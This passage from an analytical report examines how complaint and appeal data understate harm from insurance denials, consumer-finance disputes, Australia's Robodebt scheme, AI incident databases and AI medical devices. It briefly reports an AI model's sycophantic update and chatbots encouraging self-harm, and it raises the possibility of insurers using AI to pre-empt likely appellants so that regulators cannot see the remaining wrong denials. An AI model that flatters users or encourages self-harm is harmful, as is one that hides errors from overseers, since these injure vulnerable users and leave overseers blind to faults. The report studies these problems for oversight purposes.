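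The sample included people who had not appealed, so the inspectors could also see how many wrong denials stood. Insurers had reversed about 343 of the 1,631 wrong denials within three months, mostly after an appeal. The other 1,288, or 79%, still stood. Every wrong denial in the sample that someone had appealed was reversed.

The sample also allows a rough estimate of how much an overturn rate can overstate the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Of all denials in the sample, 10.5% should have been approvals but had not been reversed (13.3% minus 2.8%). KFF reports that people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019. If none of the wrong denials that still stood had been appealed, about 11% of unappealed denials were wrong. KFF puts the overturn rate that year at more than 80%, about seven times as high. The calculation combines a national figure for the year with one week at 15 insurers,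 but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

An unappealed denial was much less likely to be wrong than an appealed one, presumably because patients and doctors tend to appeal when they have a strong case. But there were so many unappealed denials that they still included most of the wrong ones.

### Why the 2022 and 2026 figures cannot be combined

The 13.3% from the sample and the minimum of 17.1% for skilled nursing facilities can both be right. The sample covers 2019 denials for all kinds of services, including scans, injections and equipment, while the later figure covers one kind of facility in 2024. Insurers may have become stricter in the meantime, or may make more mistakes about nursing care than about scans.

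The sample and the appeals data also define a wrong denial differently. In the sample, a denial was wrong if independent experts concluded from the file that the request met Medicare's rules. In the appeals data, a denial counts as wrong if the insurer reversed it, perhaps because of new documents or to avoid outside review.

Figures in the 2022 report suggest that the second definition is looser. Insurers denied about 1.5 million requests in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or 5.7%. In the 2019 sample, only 2.8% of denied requests met the coverage rules and had their denials reversed. The experts would therefore have accepted perhaps half of all the denials that were reversed. The comparison is uncertain because the confidence interval for the 2.8% extends to 5.7% and the sample counted only reversals within three months.

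The 2026 data don't show how many unappealed nursing denials were wrong. A reliable answer would need a new random sample of nursing denials, much like the samples that reviewers draw from refused applications for public benefits. Applying the earlier error rate of 13.3% to the unappealed denials would bring the total to about 28% (0.171 + 0.82 × 0.133), but that rate comes from different services and a different year, and it covers appealed and unappealed denials together.

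### Who appeals

Appeal rates probably vary far more between insurers than patients' willingness to complain does. KFF found that in 2024 people appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. This may be partly because doctors and hospitals can appeal for their patients. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so the doctors best placed to challenge its denials have close ties to the insurer. At most other insurers, a hospital that wants to free a bed has its own reason to appeal a denial.

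Appeals are also more common when more is at stake. People appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals, the most expensive of the three types of facility, but only 18% for skilled nursing facilities. Similarly, fraud victims complained more often after large losses. When an item is necessary but cheap, such as the $112 walker, people may find it easier to buy it than to appeal the denial.

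Appealing can also be very demanding for someone who is ill. Ross and Herman, who investigated AI-driven denials for the health news outlet STAT, describe a patient named Walter whose insurer stopped paying for her care when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge ruled more than a year later that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment. In the meantime, she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid.

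Most appeals are much faster. In the 2026 data, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average. But a patient waiting in hospital may face daily charges and may choose to go home with less care rather than wait for a decision. The insurer's records would then show an unappealed denial, just as they would if the patient had never needed the facility.

Insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Some of these denials may be justified, because a nursing home already provides some care. But many residents are frail or have dementia and would need a relative or staff member to appeal for them. If they rarely appeal, as seems likely, complaint-driven oversight will work worst for the people who are denied most often.

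The data insurers routinely report cannot show such patterns. CMS receives totals for each insurance contract, with no breakdown by type of service or by patients' income or race. It began a pilot in 2026 to collect data by plan and service, and expects to require this of all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. Even then, totals by service would not show which patients don't appeal.

### Predicting who will appeal

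Insurers could use AI to predict which patients are likely to complain. The 2024 Senate report describes a UnitedHealthcare working group that discussed, in December 2022 and January 2023, using machine learning to "flag" cases resembling those that people had appealed. The group said its aim was to make the correct decision early and avoid an appeal. The subcommittee suspected that the company was focusing on denials likely to be appealed rather than on wrong denials in general. The report does not show that UnitedHealthcare built such a model. CVS had planned a model to predict the number of appeals in 2020 but did not deploy it.

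The effect on oversight would depend on how the insurer used the predictions. Suppose it wrongly denies 200 patients' requests a month, and 40 of the patients appeal and win. If it used past appeals to find and fix the fault, all 200 would benefit. If it only identified the 40 likely appellants and approved their requests at the start, the successful appeals would disappear, but the other 160 patients would still go without care.

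A regulator following appeals would see the same improvement in both cases. In its July 2026 letter, the Senate subcommittee asks UnitedHealthcare for yearly numbers of denials, appeals and reversals, but those numbers could not distinguish the two cases either. A random sample of denials could show the difference because it would include some of the 160.

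## What happens after a complaint, and who benefits

In the 2019 sample of insurance denials, insurers reversed every wrong denial that someone had appealed. Complaints are often less effective than that. Companies may treat similar complaints differently, and an organisation that corrects one case may not fix the fault for everyone else. If it then uses complaints to decide what to fix, people who never complained can end up worse off than before.

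### How companies respond

The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which decides whether to pay anything. In *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, Haendler and Heimer studied complaints filed between January 2014 and March 2020. About 80% ended with an explanation and 5% with money. Complaints from low-income and heavily Black areas were about 30% less likely than others to end in payment.

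| Area the complaint came from | Complaints that ended in payment |
|---|---|
| Lowest-income fifth | 4.21% |
| Highest-income fifth | 6.26% |
| Fifth with the largest Black share | 3.95% |
| Fifth with the smallest Black share | 5.92% |

The income and race figures describe counties, not the people who complained. The data also don't show how much companies paid or which complaints deserved payment, so weaker claims could explain part of the gap. Haendler and Heimer tested some versions of that explanation. They found that complaints from poorer areas were about as readable as others and about as likely to include a refund request. Differences in the products involved did not account for the gap.

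The gap barely existed under the Obama administration and grew around the time of Donald Trump's election in 2016, before the CFPB's leadership changed. Haendler and Heimer infer that companies expected a more lenient regulator and became less generous. They suggest that richer customers lost less because those customers bring in more revenue, but they had no direct evidence.

Unequal remedies add to unequal reporting. Raval estimated that fraud victims in entirely Black areas complain 39% as often as victims in areas with no Black residents. If their complaints were also two-thirds as likely to bring payment, a victim there would be about 26% as likely to get money back (0.39 × 0.67). This is a rough illustration, because the two studies cover different complaints and compare different kinds of area.

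Differences in response times are much smaller. In *Examining persistent inequities in financial complaint resolution for older Americans and veterans*, Sun, He and Kejriwal (2026) analysed over 1.27 million CFPB complaints from 2014 to 2022 to estimate how likely companies were to respond on time. Companies generally have 15 days to respond, or 60 if they mark the case as in progress. The Washington Times (2026) gives the estimates for the first and last years.

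| Responses on time | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Service members, including veterans | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Older Americans (62 and over) | 98.2% | 98.8% |

In 2022, older people were twice as likely as the general public to get a late response (1.2% compared with 0.6%). But late responses were rare, so this gap meant only about 65 extra late responses to older people's 10,788 complaints. Service members got about 80 extra late responses to 26,533 complaints, and their gap with the general public had narrowed from a peak of 1.8 percentage points in 2016.

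USC Information Sciences Institute's *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice* describes these results as slower responses, but the study recorded only whether companies met the deadline, not how long people waited. People chose whether to identify themselves as older or as service members, so the general-public group includes some older people and service members who did not. Sun and colleagues do not infer discrimination, as there are other possible explanations, such as the extra checks that fraud cases can require.

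A company may respond promptly to a complaint and still refuse what the person asked for. The CFPB received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent over 5.9 million to companies (CFPB, 2026). It also says that credit repair businesses and others are misusing the process. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that companies seem to have responded about as promptly as in earlier years, but that consumer advocates and former CFPB employees doubt people will be satisfied with the outcome.

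### When the wording affects the remedy

People who write their complaints with AI seem to get better results. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, compared complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. Companies granted some form of relief, not necessarily money, in 49.3% of complaints probably written with AI and 39.9% of those probably written without it.

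People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also used local internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home to isolate AI's effect. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). This estimate assumes that those local characteristics affect relief only through AI use. In three experiments with 1,010 participants, clearer and more professional wording also improved a complaint's chances when the facts stayed the same.

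The quality of writing differed little between areas, so it does little to explain the gap that Haendler and Heimer found, though clear writing could still help an individual. Shin and colleagues found that people who were otherwise less likely to get relief were more likely to use AI, and suggest that AI may reduce this disparity.

Companies could also use AI to decide complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite CFPB complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three other systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two were based on GPT models, and the third on a model that gives probabilities for each remedy. Complaints in styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people got slightly better outcomes, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies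 exceeded half a percentage point.

Individual decisions were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed the facts, but decisions still differed when neither of two AI checkers found a material change. For one GPT model, putting every complaint into one standard style removed most of the education and class gaps but did not make individual decisions more consistent. An overseer who compared only group averages would miss this problem, and so would the person who complained, who sees only one version. Priest's results come from an experiment, not from a system in use at a company.

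### Why tribunal rulings did not stop Robodebt

A faulty system can keep running even when every complaint gets a fair decision. That happened with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It used data matching and simple arithmetic, not AI, so its lessons for AI are inferences.

Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights makes it appear that she earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, when she earned nothing.

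The government knew of the problem before the scheme began. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's 2023 report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials tested averaging in 2014 and found that just over 95% of the resulting debts differed from those calculated by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had also warned that such debts might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, piloted it in 2015, and about 60% of recipients did not respond to its attempts to contact them.

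People who contested their debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt and was unlawful. He reached the same conclusion four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging.

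The Department of Human Services did not appeal against Carney's rulings. First-tier hearings were private and their decisions unpublished, but an appeal would have made the cases public. The people who won got a case review, but the department rejected the tribunal's reasoning, kept everyone else in the scheme and went on averaging their incomes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes the Royal Commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and drawing general lessons from them.

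Complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, to open an inquiry in early 2017 to review the system as a whole. The Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then supplied it along with a false assurance that officials had since changed the scheme to address the legal concerns. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Both departments later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

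The government also made complaining riskier. The Royal Commission found that the government's media campaign singled out recipients who had complained, and that the responsible minister had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage criticism. Some people with alleged debts under the scheme died by suicide. Their deaths may have prompted internal reviews of their cases, but neither department undertook a substantial review of how the scheme raised debts.

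### What ended the scheme

Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and in 2018 he published an article criticising averaging. The article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to seek advice from a law firm. The firm advised in a draft that averaging was impermissible, but officials never acted on the draft or had it finalised.

Lawsuits by two recipients eventually made the government address the legality of averaging. Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt in February 2019, and the department recalculated it five days later. The Royal Commission found that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging, and that it took similar steps after Deanna Amato sued in June. But the Masterton case led government lawyers to recommend getting an authoritative opinion, which the Solicitor-General delivered in September. Counsel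 then advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

On 19 November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. The same month, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared a demand for payment under the scheme invalid. The government later said it would cancel or repay over 400,000 debts, according to the official terms of reference reproduced in Barnold Law's *Robodebt* (2022). That is more than 900 for each of the 431 tribunal cases.

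A class action began on the day of the announcement, so it did not cause the halt. The judge who heard it later said that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing so that a court could settle the question.

The two lawsuits stopped the scheme because they took the question of averaging to a court whose ruling the government could not limit to one person's case. Their argument about averaging was no stronger than the one in the earlier appeals.

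### Learning from the complaints that arrive

An organisation that does try to learn from complaints can still learn mostly about the people who complain. Suppose an AI model wrongly denies benefits to 500 people in each of two groups, and people in Group A are four times as likely to appeal as people in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied | 500 | 500 |
| Appeal | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
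| Win the appeal (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| Appeal and lose | 40 | 10 |
| Never appeal | 300 | 450 |
| Left uncorrected | 340 | 460 |

The overturn rate is 80% in both groups, so a regulator comparing those rates would see no difference. But 120 more people in Group B than in Group A are left with a wrong decision. The model's developers also receive 160 corrected cases from Group A and only 40 from Group B.

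What happens next depends on why the model made the errors. If it misreads the same kind of payslip in both groups, the 160 corrections from Group A will help Group B too. If it misreads payslips in Group A but confuses similar surnames in Group B, the developers have four times as much evidence about the payslip errors and will probably fix those first. Group B's errors would continue, and the gap between the groups would grow.

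Group B could also end up worse off than before. Suppose staff checked every case used to train the original model, but the developers retrain it on its own decisions. They relabel each reversed denial as an approval and assume every other denial was right. The new training data then include 460 wrong denials from Group B and 340 from Group A, all labeled as correct. The retrained model may deny more people with similar cases.

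*NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023) suggests training classifiers on companies' past responses to CFPB complaints to help decide whether new complaints deserve relief. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* describes a model that predicts payment from a complaint's text. A model trained this way learns what companies paid, which may differ from what they owed. If companies paid less often in poorer areas for reasons unrelated to merit, and the text contained clues to where people lived, the model could learn to predict payment less often for people in those areas.

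Agencies can also use complaints to decide where to inspect. Suppose an agency used to divide 100 inspections equally between the districts where the two groups live, and now allocates them in proportion to successful appeals. Group A's district gets 80 and Group B's falls from 50 to 20, although the model makes the same number of errors in both. Inspectors will find more problems in Group A's district because they look there more often. If the agency uses those findings to plan the next round, it may think the allocation was right.

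These effects on retraining and inspections are predicted, not measured. Neither of the two papers on complaint outcomes tracks whether a deployed system improves more for groups that complain more. OpenAI's sycophantic update is evidence that user feedback can make a deployed model worse, but OpenAI did not compare groups with different reporting rates. A direct test would measure each group's error rate in random samples of cases before and after retraining, and check whether it fell further in the group that appealed more.

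### When one complaint can protect everyone

A strong reply to this argument is that complaints can be useful without being representative. If one successful appeal led to a system review that found the cause of the errors, the agency could correct all 1,000 wrong denials, including those of the 750 people who never appealed and the 50 who appealed and lost. Group B's low appeal rate would then matter much less, because any one of its 40 successful appeals could start the review.

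There is some evidence that action against a whole company helps different groups more equally. Haendler and Heimer studied two large settlements involving the CFPB, one with the student loan company Navient and one with Wells Fargo, a bank that had opened fraudulent accounts in its customers' names. Complaints against both companies rose, and the changes in how often people complained and how likely they were to get money were similar in richer and poorer areas. But these are only two cases, and the data cover only people who complained.

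A complaint can protect other people only if someone recognises that the fault goes beyond one case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions without waiting for complaints. A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that most still had no agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal outcomes. In many cases, agencies sent documents instead of attending the hearing.

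The reviewer also needs accurate information and enough authority to make the organisation respond. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2024), which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, can refer a systemic issue to an advisory council. It proposed an inquiry into income apportionment, another method of dividing up welfare recipients' income. But the Department of Social Services announced that month that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law, despite a recent tribunal decision casting doubt on its method.

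A lawsuit can lose its wider effect if the organisation settles with the claimant before the court rules. A class action makes this harder because it covers many people, but those people need a legal right to sue together and a question in common. In Robodebt, the question was whether averaging could prove a debt. People rejected by an AI system for many different reasons may find it harder to identify a common question. In the United States, many financial companies' contracts also require private arbitration, which stops customers from joining class actions (Huang, 2026, *Financial Institutions Use Forced Arbitration Clauses*).

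The remedy must then reach people who did not ask for it. The Australian government could identify Robodebt debts from its own records, so people did not each have to prove that income averaging was unlawful. An AI company that keeps no record of whom its system rejected, or that pays only those who submit a claim, would leave many people who never complained without a remedy, even after a successful review of the system.

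Finally, someone affected by the fault has to complain. Robodebt used the same method for every debt it calculated by averaging income, so any recipient could in effect challenge that method on behalf of the rest. Sceptical users did much the same for others with ChatGPT's sycophantic update. A narrower fault may affect nobody who is able and willing to complain.

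## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

Many complaints stay private, as the early tribunal rulings on Robodebt did, so people outside the organisation never learn of the fault. Incident databases collect and publish reports of AI harms so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. The idea comes from aviation. Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that specialist teams investigate air accidents in detail, while AI databases rely mainly on the press. A harm therefore usually has to trouble the person who suffers it and interest a journalist before it enters a database.

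### How a harm enters a database

A local newspaper's report that a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice could enter the AI Incident Database if a contributor reads it and submits it through a web form. An editor then checks whether the report describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The database groups articles about the same event under one incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit stories they happen to come across, though some use keyword alerts, searches and machine translation.

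The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news articles and doesn't need anyone to submit a report. A news-monitoring platform groups articles about the same AI-related event, and language models classify each group as an incident if the event has led to harm, a hazard if it plausibly could, or neither. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article about the same event that appears a week later may become a separate incident.

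In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The monitor is larger partly because it collects news automatically, but it contains many duplicates and general articles about a type of harm. When they searched its 2025 entries for American cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

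In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined both databases with a third, AIAAIC, which also covers controversies over algorithms and automation. They screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a public database. For each filter, the table adds an example of a harm it could exclude.

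| Filter | What has to happen | A harm that could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is detectable | A child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | An applicant never learns that software rejected her |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A worker complains aloud to a manager, who writes nothing down |
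| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company settles a customer's claim in private |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A newspaper covers the case in a language no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Many small harms add up without any single event |

Detection and attribution closely resemble the naming and blaming stages of a complaint, so incident databases also miss harms that nobody notices. The later filters can remove even harms that somebody complained about.

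The law does little to make these harms public. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the serious incident reports required by the EU's AI Act go to authorities, not to the public. California's frontier AI law and New York's forthcoming one do not require public disclosure of incidents either, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Companies seldom disclose incidents voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

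The chances of passing each filter multiply, as they do for the stages of a complaint. A harm with a 50% chance of passing each of the six filters has about a 1.6% chance of entering the database. At 20% per filter, the chance is about 1 in 16,000.

Mengesha and colleagues think the harms most likely to be recorded in incident databases are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to make themselves heard. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and draws a public statement from the company, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They give algorithmic bias that people challenge in court a moderate chance of being recorded. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford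 to sue, and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

### Who chooses the stories

A small group of people supplies most of the AI Incident Database. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the other 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The most common sources were British and American outlets such as the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times.

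Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, which they describe as almost exclusively from English-language media. The number of articles attached to an incident does not reliably measure public attention, because one prolific contributor often supplies most of them. One such contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking when further articles added nothing new or when they ran out of time. The interests of a few contributors can also affect how heavily the database covers a topic. It contained seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a gunfire-locating system, and the researchers suspect that this is partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

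These habits make it hard to draw conclusions about who AI harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Malicious use played a part in 198, often through deepfakes, and most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the system. An earlier study of AI incidents of all kinds found that the great majority harmed the system's own users. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to real differences between generative AI and older systems. They may be right, but they acknowledge that the press may over-report sensational harms such as deepfakes, while students and employees have reason to conceal unauthorised use of AI. It is impossible to tell from the incidents alone how much of the contrast comes from reporting.

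Incident databases capture children's experiences even less directly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. All came through third parties, such as journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account. A child who felt harmed but told nobody, or whose parents saw no cause for concern, could not appear in the dataset.

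### Official reports on medical devices

Compulsory reporting does not fully solve these problems. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and health facilities such as hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices, including those that use AI, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For manufacturers, these include deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. But a manufacturer can report only what it learns about, often because a patient or a laboratory has contacted it.

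Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, which together make 63% of the total. The four most-reported product types accounted for 82%. (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but its breakdown by product does not support this.)

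The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues note that nobody knows how often people use each device, and that these manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Some faults are also easier to spot than others. A laboratory can repeat a test that has named the wrong microbe, and a patient can take another glucose reading. If software and a radiologist both miss a tumour on a scan, the radiologist doesn't know at the time that there is anything to report. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, radiology accounts for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by December 2025, and microbiology for only six devices. Yet a single microbiology system produced a third of the reports that Babic and colleagues found.

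Most AI medical devices have no reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 devices in the FDA's reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Only 52 (6%) appeared in the FDA's reports, and 826 (91%) were in neither source.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 22 appeared in neither source. Some reports may exist under names the search did not match, but an overseer relying on these sources would have had no warning about those 22 devices. Reports were still informative, since 14 of the 52 devices in the FDA's reports (27%) had been recalled, compared with 3% of the rest. Part of that difference may arise because recalls prompt people to report.

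Babic and colleagues also found that every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. The form divides events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, categories that suit a broken implant better than software that works worse for one group of patients. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and there was no indication that the device had caused either death. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a separate analysis of 266 device reports in which 16% described actual harm. It concludes that such reports show that harm can happen but do not reliably show how often.

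### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Like a complaint rate, an incident count mixes harm with reporting, and it also depends on how much people use AI:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × chance that a harm enters the database

A rise in one of these can hide a fall in another.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares AI incidents with AI use. Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. If the chance of recording a harm stayed the same, AI became much safer per dollar spent.

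But the chance that a harm is recorded may have changed. More public interest in AI leads to more reports, but a chatbot's false answer may have been news in 2023 and too ordinary to mention by 2025. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting is much the stronger effect. If a harm in 2025 had only a tenth of the chance of being recorded that it had in 2023, the true number of harms would have grown more than 20-fold, almost as fast as spending. The data can't show whether the chance of recording fell this way or stayed the same.

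Spending is also an imperfect measure of use, because prices fell and many incidents involve consumers. Trout and colleagues repeated the analysis with a wider mix of measures, including lawsuits, content moderation figures and the number of ChatGPT users. Incidents per unit of use still fell by more than 80%. They say this result describes three years of data and does not establish how large the risk is.

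Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate harm and use separately for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behavior, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
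| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The researchers estimate that harmful conversations increased by about two-thirds, although the database alone would have suggested that the problem had grown sixfold. Over the same period, the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

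The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to all chatbots and take the rate of bad responses from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging. The true share of harmful conversations was therefore probably lower. The researchers gave only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability that the data were insufficient to tell.

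### How a ranking by count misleads

Dealing first with the risks that have the most incidents can be a mistake, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| | Deepfake scams | Wrongful credit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed in a year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that a case enters the database | 5% | 0.005% |
| Incidents recorded | 50 | 5 |

The database records ten times as many scams as credit refusals, although the refusals harm a hundred times as many people. Suppose newspapers take an interest in credit scoring and the chance of recording a refusal rises to 0.05%. The database will then record 50 refusals the following year, the same as the number of scams, even though lenders refuse no more people than before. An overseer would also want to know how badly each harm affects people, which neither the number of records nor the number of people harmed measures.

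The example counts each person as one incident, but in real databases the units also vary. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover hundreds of cases and others only one. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode, including later lawsuits and investigations, as a single incident. By that rule, a scheme on the scale of Robodebt, with over 400,000 debts, would count the same as one embarrassing chatbot reply.

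Among AI incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues classified 316 as sexualisation and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They warn that this ranking reflects what gets reported publicly, because a fake nude image circulating in a school causes an immediate scandal, whereas dependency develops in private. They also record only one type of harm to the child per incident, so they count the death of a 14-year-old who had formed a months-long relationship with a chatbot as loss of life but not as dependency.

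### What the databases can establish

A single well-documented incident can prove that a harm happens outside the laboratory, even without an estimate of its frequency. The reporter's motives do not matter if the facts are sound. Such an incident gives an overseer who had dismissed the risk as hypothetical a reason to start a system review.

Incidents can also show how a harm comes about. In one case from the study of children, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues attribute the severity of the harm more to the lack of a human check before the armed response than to the software's mistake. In another case, students at a Spanish school used an app to create fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards meant to protect its users could not have helped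 them.

How much readers can learn from an incident record depends on its sources. Richards and colleagues describe a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind a fatal self-driving car crash, for which regulators had published detailed investigations. Most incidents have only press coverage, which seldom explains how the system worked, and companies rarely add the missing details. Editors had marked 163 reports as responses to incidents, but only five were official public statements from the organisation responsible, and none of these had enough technical detail to help others avoid the same fault.

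An incident count, like a complaint count, sets a lower bound on harm once someone has removed the duplicates and checked the allegations. Checking matters because, for example, the FDA's reports contain two entries marked as deaths but no evidence that an AI device killed anyone. Even a sound lower bound may be far below the true figure. Twelve matching entries are compatible with estimates of both 40,000 and 4 million harmful conversations. For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, along with data from the companies that run the systems.

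## Estimating harm from complaint data when reporting is uneven

Overseers can use four statistical methods to try to infer who suffered harm from records of who reported it. Each method supplements the complaint count with a different kind of information: the make-up of the reference population, repeat reports of the same event, a second list, or records of people who never reported. Each also relies on an assumption about reporting that overseers cannot fully check with the data. Most of the evidence comes from studies of vaccines, city trees, violent deaths and emergency departments, so applying it to AI is an inference.

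### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of the population

Suppose women make up 40% of a bank's loan applicants but 70% of the people who report an unfair refusal. Their share of complainants is 1.75 times their share of applicants. Either the bank treats women worse, or women report more readily.

Dai and colleagues (2025) separate the two explanations with what they call the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports from a group divided by the number of its members who suffered the harm. If every report comes from a harmed person, this ratio equals the reporting rate. But it also counts mistaken reports, so it can exceed 100%.

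A group's relative risk is its harm rate divided by the harm rate of the whole population. A harm rate equals a complaint rate divided by a report-to-incidence ratio, so:

relative risk = (group's complaint rate ÷ overall complaint rate) ÷ (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ overall ratio)

The first bracket is the group's overrepresentation, 1.75 in the example. Call the lowest plausible value of that bracket β, and the highest plausible value of the second bracket b. Dividing the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator gives a lower limit:

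relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

If no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above average, b is 1.25. Women's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so they are unfairly refused at least 40% more often than the average applicant. An overseer cannot determine b from the reports alone and has to assume a value or find outside evidence, such as the customer lists that Raval used to study fraud victims.

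Reports arrive one at a time, and an overseer will want to check for a pattern after each one. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because repeating it often enough will eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow repeated checking.

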